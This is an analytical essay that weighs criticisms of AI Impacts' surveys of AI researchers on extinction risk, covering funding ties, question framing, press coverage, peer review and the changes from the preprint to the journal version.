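Some critics object more to who funds and writes the surveys than to who answers them. They say that a movement already worried about extinction pays for the survey, people close to that movement write the questions, and news outlets then report that AI researchers are worried too. Scientific American compiled the most detailed version of this criticism in early 2024.

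The funding comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and time to do as much good as possible. Many of its supporters rank extinction from AI among the most urgent problems. Grace and colleagues name two funders in their journal article, the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American also lists Effective Altruism Funds among AI Impacts' backers.

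The charge combines three claims that need different evidence: that funders shaped the results, that the authors' interests shaped the choice of questions, and that publicity shaped what was reported.

### The complaints and Grace's replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the other questions, but would rather see funding for careful analysis of each risk and benefit.

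Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the questions invite speculation about extinction without giving a mechanism, and that this vagueness distracts from harms AI is already causing. Weiss-Blatt, who had earlier criticized the extinction questions in Techdirt, said people in AI were growing less willing to let effective altruism set the agenda.

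Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized AI Impacts for leaving FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics, out of its sample. She had ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work, and she guessed that junior people were more likely to reply. In the 2023 survey, heavily cited researchers were about 30% less likely than average to respond, which supports her guess.

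Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. She thought the criticism that her team are effective altruists was "probably hard to head off". She said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to destroy humanity, and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people think.

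That is a good reason to doubt that the team would bend results to fit a shared belief. It is weaker evidence about the choice of subject, because people who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone may all find the question unusually interesting.

### Whether funders shaped the results

AI Impacts gives two arguments against this claim in its FAQ. The first is that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. The second is that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, to reduce non-response bias. The group says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

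The argument from easy funding is weaker than it looks. Funding may be easy to find because the survey covers what these funders want to know. In that case nobody needs to distort anything, and the funders' influence is over which surveys get money. The argument about payments is better, but it concerns who answers, since paying a skeptic $50 doesn't change how the questions are worded.

The published results support AI Impacts more strongly than either argument does. A team trying to please funders who worry about extinction would have been tempted to play down several of these results. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, a figure Grace and colleagues put in their abstract. About 38% wanted faster AI progress over the next five years, slightly more than the 35% who wanted slower progress.

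AI Impacts also compares its findings with surveys by other teams. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Only about 5% of the target population took part, and the question didn't ask how probable such a catastrophe was. Still, a different team asking a different question also found a worried minority of more than a third, so AI Impacts' funding is unlikely to explain that finding.

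The acknowledgments do show how close the authors and funders are. The authors thank Alexander Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for help with the research. The list is long and also includes the statistician Nate Silver and Baobao Zhang, who led a competing survey, so the help may have been no more than comments on a draft. But the authors don't say in the funding statement whether the funders had any role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

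There is no evidence that funders altered the results, and the team's open data would make such changes fairly easy to detect.

### Whether the authors' interests shaped the questions

Here the critics have a better case, and the FAQ hardly addresses it.

Dietterich's point about assuming HLMI is correct for the five-outcome question. For someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist, the answer overstates the total risk:

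chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI = chance that HLMI ever exists × chance of that outcome if it does

A respondent who gives HLMI a 60% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, puts the overall risk at only 3%. But the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment don't assume that HLMI will exist, and in 2023 more respondents gave at least a 10% chance on those questions than on the one that does. Removing the assumption probably wouldn't have made the results less alarming.

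In the same wave, AI Impacts added questions about risks other than extinction. It asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years.

| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
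| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Two of the other six scenarios resemble the classic worry about losing control of AI. In one, a powerful system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, and in the other, systems with the wrong goals reduce the role of humans in making decisions. These come seventh and tenth when Grace and colleagues rank all eleven scenarios by the share of "extreme" concern. They asked a question whose answer could make their supposed cause look secondary, and they published the result.

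The only reason Grace and colleagues give for the new questions is that they wanted "to probe the nature of future AI systems and diverse potential risks". They don't mention critics, so it is unclear whether complaints about the earlier focus on extinction prompted the change.

AI Impacts also tested a change to its question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research. The old version gave four examples of such research, one of them on long-term existential risks. Half the 2023 respondents saw a fifth example, on finding and reducing biases in AI models. The answers barely differed (p = 0.56), and with 1,329 respondents the test would probably have detected a difference larger than about 0.2 standard deviations. The authors give no reason for adding the example.

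The result suggests that support for safety research doesn't depend on leaving present-day harms out of the definition. It also limits what can be concluded from the 70% who wanted a higher priority, because someone who wants more work on biased hiring software and someone who wants more work on extinction risk could both have answered "more".

The way AI Impacts distributed the questions still reflects its interests. About half the respondents rated the eleven scenarios, while nearly everyone answered two questions that mentioned extinction. Respondents also gave probabilities for extinction but levels of concern for the scenarios. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario can seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. Readers therefore can't tell how respondents weigh extinction against misinformation. Adding extinction as a twelfth scenario would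 allow that comparison.

AI Impacts says in its FAQ that half the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. This is its reply to people who assume the survey was about doom from the start. The group doesn't discuss whether rating those scenarios first changed how people then answered about extinction, though it may have. The scenarios were new in 2023, the year in which the share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

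Seeing the scenarios first would explain the whole fall only if the share was about 28% among those who did and 48% among the rest. An effect that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Because the software assigned the scenarios at random, comparing the two halves would be a reliable test of the effect.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers a more open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, the team reports finding "a very different story" from the familiar one about existential threats. This appears to be the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that AI Impacts criticizes for its 4% response rate.

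The two surveys conflict less than the headlines suggest. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as the greatest worry, and the answers about the eleven scenarios show that many ESPAI respondents might well have done so. But the open question has an advantage, because it doesn't suggest an answer. AI Impacts could ask it of a few hundred respondents before they see any list of risks. Its scenario question let people add an "other" worry, but only 115 did, and they had just read eleven suggestions.

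Mitchell's criticism of the sample matters less for the overall results. FAccT and AIES are small compared with NeurIPS, so including their authors would barely have changed a median based on thousands of answers. Reporting their answers separately would have been more useful, since they specialize in AI's social effects.

AI Impacts widened its sample in 2023. According to Scientific American, Grace and her colleagues said they had worked to address earlier criticisms, especially that too few people had responded to represent the field. The link between a criticism and a change in the survey is unusually clear here, although a larger sample can't correct for bias in who chooses to reply.

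### Whether publicity shaped what was reported

When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it listed "six interesting bits", starting with the drop in the expected time to human-level performance rather than with extinction. The preprint's abstract also begins with forecast dates, and it mentions the optimistic majority before the extinction figures.

Most of the press focused on the extinction risk. New Scientist's headline gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction, according to *Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence's Émile Torres weighs in* (2024), a Case Western Reserve University notice about a researcher there who urged people not to panic. Semafor used the same figure. IT Brew instead wrote about what else in the survey might frighten people.

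However, Grace's own comments encouraged the emphasis on extinction. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* repeats her comment to New Scientist that it is "an important signal" that "most AI researchers" don't dismiss the idea that advanced AI "destroys humanity". She added that this general belief is more telling than the exact percentage. Her advice about the number is sensible, but "most AI researchers" generalizes from the 15% who replied, and "destroys humanity" leaves out futures in which people survive without power.

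The same newspaper described Grace as a researcher at MIRI, while the paper lists her at AI Impacts. MIRI's logo may have made little difference to response rates, but readers may reasonably want to know that Grace, who was explaining the result, has links to an institute known for warning about human extinction from AI.

So the press did most of the selecting, though AI Impacts' labels and interviews contributed. The admission in the FAQ that "extinction" can be a misleading summary is relevant here, unlike the answer about funders, but it came almost two years after the headlines.

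### Peer review

AI Impacts also answers people who suspect that its work couldn't get into an academic journal. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper on the 2016 wave in 2018 and the article on the 2022 and 2023 waves in October 2025. The associate editor for the later article was Virginia Dignum, who works on responsible AI rather than extinction risk.

The 2023 wave met other standards of academic research too. The University of Bonn's ethics committee approved the project. The team preregistered the survey and its analysis, and released the anonymized data and full questionnaire. Anyone can rerun the timing analysis with Adamczewski's open code. These safeguards make it hard to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the answers, but they don't stop a team from asking mostly about what interests it, or a journalist from quoting one figure out of fifty.

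AI Impacts argues in the FAQ that reviewers had "essentially" checked the method years before the second article, because the 2016 survey was nearly identical. That is fair for the timing questions, but the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment were first asked in 2022, so the reviewers of the 2016 paper never saw them. When Harris and his colleagues made one of those questions famous in March 2023, no journal had reviewed it, and none published it for another two and a half years.

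AI Impacts' practical reason for not waiting for journal publication is that journals are slow and costly, and results like these are most interesting when they are new. The timing of the 2023 results supports this. They came out as a preprint within three months of the survey, but the journal version took another 21 months, by which time the forecasts were two years old.

### The preprint and the journal version

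The main findings are the same in both versions. The changes are mostly in how the authors describe them and how much they disclose.

| | Preprint, January 2024 | Journal article, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the abstract | "In the largest survey of its kind" | Gives the date and number of respondents |
| Bias in the abstract | Not mentioned | Two sentences, on steps to limit bias and on similar response rates across most groups |
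| What 48% of optimists gave at least a 5% chance | "extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction" | "extremely bad outcomes" |
| Mean answers to the direct extinction questions, 2023 | 16% in general, 19% from inability to control AI, 14% within 100 years | Charted without numbers in the main text |
| Funders named | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund |

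The abstract is more accurate without "such as human extinction", because the question behind that figure also covers other disasters. Leaving out the means is a small loss. A minority of very high answers raised them to roughly three to four times the 5% median usually quoted.

The section on limitations has the same three topics in both versions, namely the difficulty of forecasting, participation and the change of sample. Grace and colleagues added most to the part on participation:

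- the response rate for 2022, beside the one for 2023
- the share of respondents who finished each survey
- the share of people who answered the questions they saw
- the use of payments to raise the response rate
- the small shares who had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI (7.6%) or its social impacts

They also toned down an inference. In the preprint, they argued that respondents were unlikely to give radically lower risk estimates after seeing more examples of rare events, because those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. In the article, they say only that this pattern is the opposite of what one might expect if such examples had a large effect on respondents.

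By contrast, the journal's summary of results leaves out the preprint's points that respondents worried about many things besides extinction, and that over half of them found over half of the scenarios substantially or extremely concerning. The abstract keeps a version of this.

Grace and colleagues don't say what prompted any of these changes. The additions on participation match complaints critics made in January 2024, but journal reviewers could easily have asked for the same things. Neither version lists the authors' ties to effective altruism or to their funders as a limitation.

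### The wait for the 2024 results

AI Impacts took much longer to publish its next wave. In the online forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys that had also found a risk of about 5%. Grace replied on July 30, 2025, that the 2024 results should be out soon. At the end of October she published the FAQ, partly to clear up misunderstandings before those results appeared, and still described them as "coming soon". A reader left a comment to nudge her.

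The group has since reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, at least ten months after the end of the year it ran the survey. The delay fits badly with the argument that survey results are most valuable when fresh, but also with the idea that the group chases headlines.

AI Impacts says in the FAQ that it contacted "tens of thousands" of people in 2024. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate for 1,580 respondents would be no more than 8%, about half the rate in 2023.
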